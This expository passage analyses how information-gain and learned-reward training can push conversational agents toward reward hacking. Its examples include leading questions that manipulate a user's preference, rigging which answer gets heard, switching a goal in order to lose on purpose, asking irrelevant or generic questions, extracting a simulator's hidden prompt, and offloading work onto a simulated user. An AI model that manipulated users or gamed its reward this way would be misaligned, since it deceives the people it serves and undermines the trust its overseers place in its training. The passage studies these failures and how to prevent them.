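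Scoring belief updates can teach an agent to guess when facts interact. In the troubleshooting task, an update after an informative reply gets +1 if the probability of the right fault rises and −1 otherwise. Under that rule, an agent that learns the first coin's result and correctly stays at 50% always gets −1, while an agent that guesses gets +1 half the time. The basic version gives 0 for an unchanged belief, so guessing has no such advantage.

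Facts that cancel each other cause problems under both versions. If the pump is at fault and the second mechanic says "valve", an agent that updates correctly lowers its probability that the pump is at fault and receives a reward of −1.

Zou and colleagues prove that marks on questions help if they are right more often than wrong, counting the most important turns more heavily. They judge whether a mark is right partly by what the question contributes later in the conversation, so asking about the first coin is good if the agent later asks about the second. The proof leaves out how training on one turn affects the agent's behaviour at other turns, a significant omission when facts are useful only together.

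### Changing the target instead of learning it

An agent that uses answers well can also earn reward by leading the user to an answer. Suppose it is booking a trip for a user who doesn't mind whether they go by train or plane, and it thinks the user is equally likely to choose either. A neutral question gets the reply "I don't mind", which earns no reward. So the agent says, "Most people find the train much more relaxing. You'd prefer that, wouldn't you?" The user agrees, and the agent is now 95% sure they will choose the train. The entropy of its belief has fallen from 1 bit to 0.29, so a reward for entropy reduction gives it 0.71 bits, even though the user had no settled preference to discover.

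Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that are still learning what to aim for while they act. Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. How much control the child has depends on what the parents would say:

- The parents always agree, though the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The learning process is "uninfluenceable".
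- Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child can choose whom to ask but can't push the result towards banking. The process is "unriggable" but not uninfluenceable.
- The mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this. The child chooses the career by choosing the parent, so the process is "riggable".

The condition that rules out rigging concerns averages. For the trip, with h for the conversation so far, h′ for the finished conversation and π for the agent's policy, it is:

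Σ P(h′ | h, π) × P(train | h′) = the same number for every policy π

The agent's questions must not change the average final probability of the train. If half of all users prefer the train and half the plane, the probability after a neutral question is 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest, which averages 50%. The leading question raises the average to 95%, so it breaks this condition.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 for either career. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the father is better by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, and that any riggable one can if someone relabels the possible goals.

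The researchers also trained agents in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They defined the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared an agent that accepts the first answer it hears with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her.

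| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the correct goal | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (known) | Asks no one and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
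| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because only a spoken answer counts. In the second row, it refuses to ask, because a spoken answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. Similarly, in conversation, an agent might ask for a formal "yes" it can predict or avoid a question that could make its task harder.

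The third row shows that being unriggable is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it may switch the rule so that it earns 1 if its side loses. Either way, the chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 50%, so the unriggability condition holds. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The condition would also not rule out a booking agent that talked every train lover into flying and every flyer into taking the train.

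### Fixing the target in advance

An uninfluenceable process avoids these problems because its target depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but this doesn't change its goal.

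For the trip, the target could be the preference the user would have stated in reply to a neutral question. A training program with a simulated user can record this preference before the conversation starts. IGPO, CIGAsk and the τ-Bench clarifier all fix their targets in advance. If the recorded preference is the train for half of the users and the plane for the other half, the leading question produces a log-probability gain of +0.93 bits for the first group and −3.32 bits for the second. The average is −1.2 bits, so training would discourage the leading question.

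An agent can distort its estimate of a target even when the target doesn't change. In Wan and colleagues' teaching experiment, each simulated student's learning style stayed the same, but the agent rewarded for entropy reduction steered the conversation so that the user model produced similar estimates for every student.

Real preferences also change for good reasons. A user who wanted the train may switch to the plane on learning that the train takes nine hours. If the target is the original preference, the agent loses reward for mentioning the travel time. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and say that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

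### Does a predictable answer have any value?

An agent that looks for the most valuable questions might seem bound to look for manipulative ones. If a series of questions would lead the user to approve a terrible plan, that approval could look like very valuable information.

One reply is that an agent gains no information by asking a question whose answer it can predict, because it should already have updated its belief. This is the martingale property that He and colleagues used to test language models. On this view, asking about a terrible plan is a problem only if the agent words the question to get a particular answer, and a good Bayesian has no reason to do that. If the agent is unsure whether the user wants the plan, people would prefer it to ask.

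The reply works only if the agent treats the answer as evidence of something that was already true. If the agent treats the answer as permission, it still has a reason to seek a predictable "yes", as did the agent in the grid that walked to its mother. The reply also doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong, because the agent then sees no value in asking and goes ahead with the terrible plan.

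Reinforcement learning weakens the reply further, because a model can learn to ask leading questions without foreseeing the effect of their wording. If leading questions happen to produce larger measured gains, training makes them more frequent.

### Surprising answers that don't help

A curiosity reward, which gives more reward for answers the agent failed to predict, would favour answers that are hard to predict but irrelevant, like the coin toss that revealed nothing about a person's taste in films. Suppose an agent has to find out which of two months a user wants to travel in. The month has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the roll of a die has 2.58, so the agent would ask the user to roll a die instead, and could keep asking for rolls forever. Measuring information gain about a fixed target, here the month, removes this incentive.

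This helps only as far as the target is narrow and the measurement is accurate. If the target is everything about the user, almost any personal detail earns a reward. A language model's probabilities may also shift a little after an irrelevant reply. Suppose each such reply moves the log probability of the right month up or down by 0.1 bits at random. These changes average zero, but if the program counts every decrease as zero, each pointless question earns 0.05 bits on average, and twenty of them earn as much as asking about the month.

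InfoPO rewards any reply that changes the agent's next message, without reference to a target. Kong and colleagues therefore checked whether agents learned to ask broad questions that draw long, irrelevant replies. They compared questions about a specific detail the task needs, such as an order number, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" They made this comparison for the full method, which lowers the weight of the information reward when the final scores in a group differ, and for a version with a fixed weight.

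| | Changing weight | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a specific question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

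When the weight on the information reward was fixed, generic questions earned more than specific ones, and conversations became longer. Among turns with responses of similar length, specific questions earned 0.32 more than generic ones under the changing weight and 0.06 less under the fixed one. Both versions used the same formula for the information reward, so the difference comes from what the agents had learned to do. Performance was also sensitive to β, the maximum weight of the information reward. It was stable for values between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell sharply at 2.0.

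This is direct evidence that agents can exploit an information reward and that the outcome reward can limit that exploitation. But the evidence is about how specific the questions were, and a specific question can still be unnecessary. For example, an agent could ask for an order number it doesn't need and then use the number in its next message.

### Users who answer too readily

The reward also depends on how the simulated user answers. Deng and colleagues made their simulator strict because generic questions earn high rewards when the simulator volunteers everything. If a request lacks three facts worth 1 bit each and the simulator volunteers all of them, "Could you tell me more?" earns as much as three specific questions together, and more if each question carries a penalty.

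A simulator that answers only specific questions has the opposite bias, because the agent never learns when a general question would work. If the simulator is a language model, its prompt usually contains the user's goal. An agent could in principle earn the whole reward by getting the simulator to repeat that prompt, a tactic that would be useless with a person.

Training can't correct these habits if the simulator never behaves the way people do. In Ask2Decide, for example, people who rejected a plan left out the fact that would have corrected it far more often than a simulator with a simple prompt did.

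Kong and colleagues tested whether an agent trained with one simulated user could serve another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then changed only the user:

| Simulated user in the test | UserGym | ColBench (programming) | τ²-Bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as in training | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini with stricter instructions to avoid errors | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
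| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

The agent did at least as well with each new user, so it had not simply learned the quirks of GPT-4o-mini. But both replacements were meant to make fewer mistakes than the original, which makes this an easy test of transfer. A harder test would use people, or simulators that forget details and answer vaguely. When Bao and colleagues blanked out replies, an agent trained on complete replies lost more than 12 points, which suggests that the results of a harder test would be worse. Kong and colleagues swapped users only for InfoPO, so the table doesn't show whether an information reward transfers better or worse than an outcome reward.

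An agent can come to depend on a helpful simulator even when it is trained without an information reward. Zou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench's telephone-support tasks, where both the agent and a user played by GPT-4o can carry out repairs. With outcome rewards alone, the agent increasingly told the user to do the repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the agent's own tools remained hard. With AREW, the agent used its own tools more, and the average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for outcome rewards alone. The simulated user could usually follow the repair instructions, but the first agent's approach would fail immediately with a customer who couldn't.
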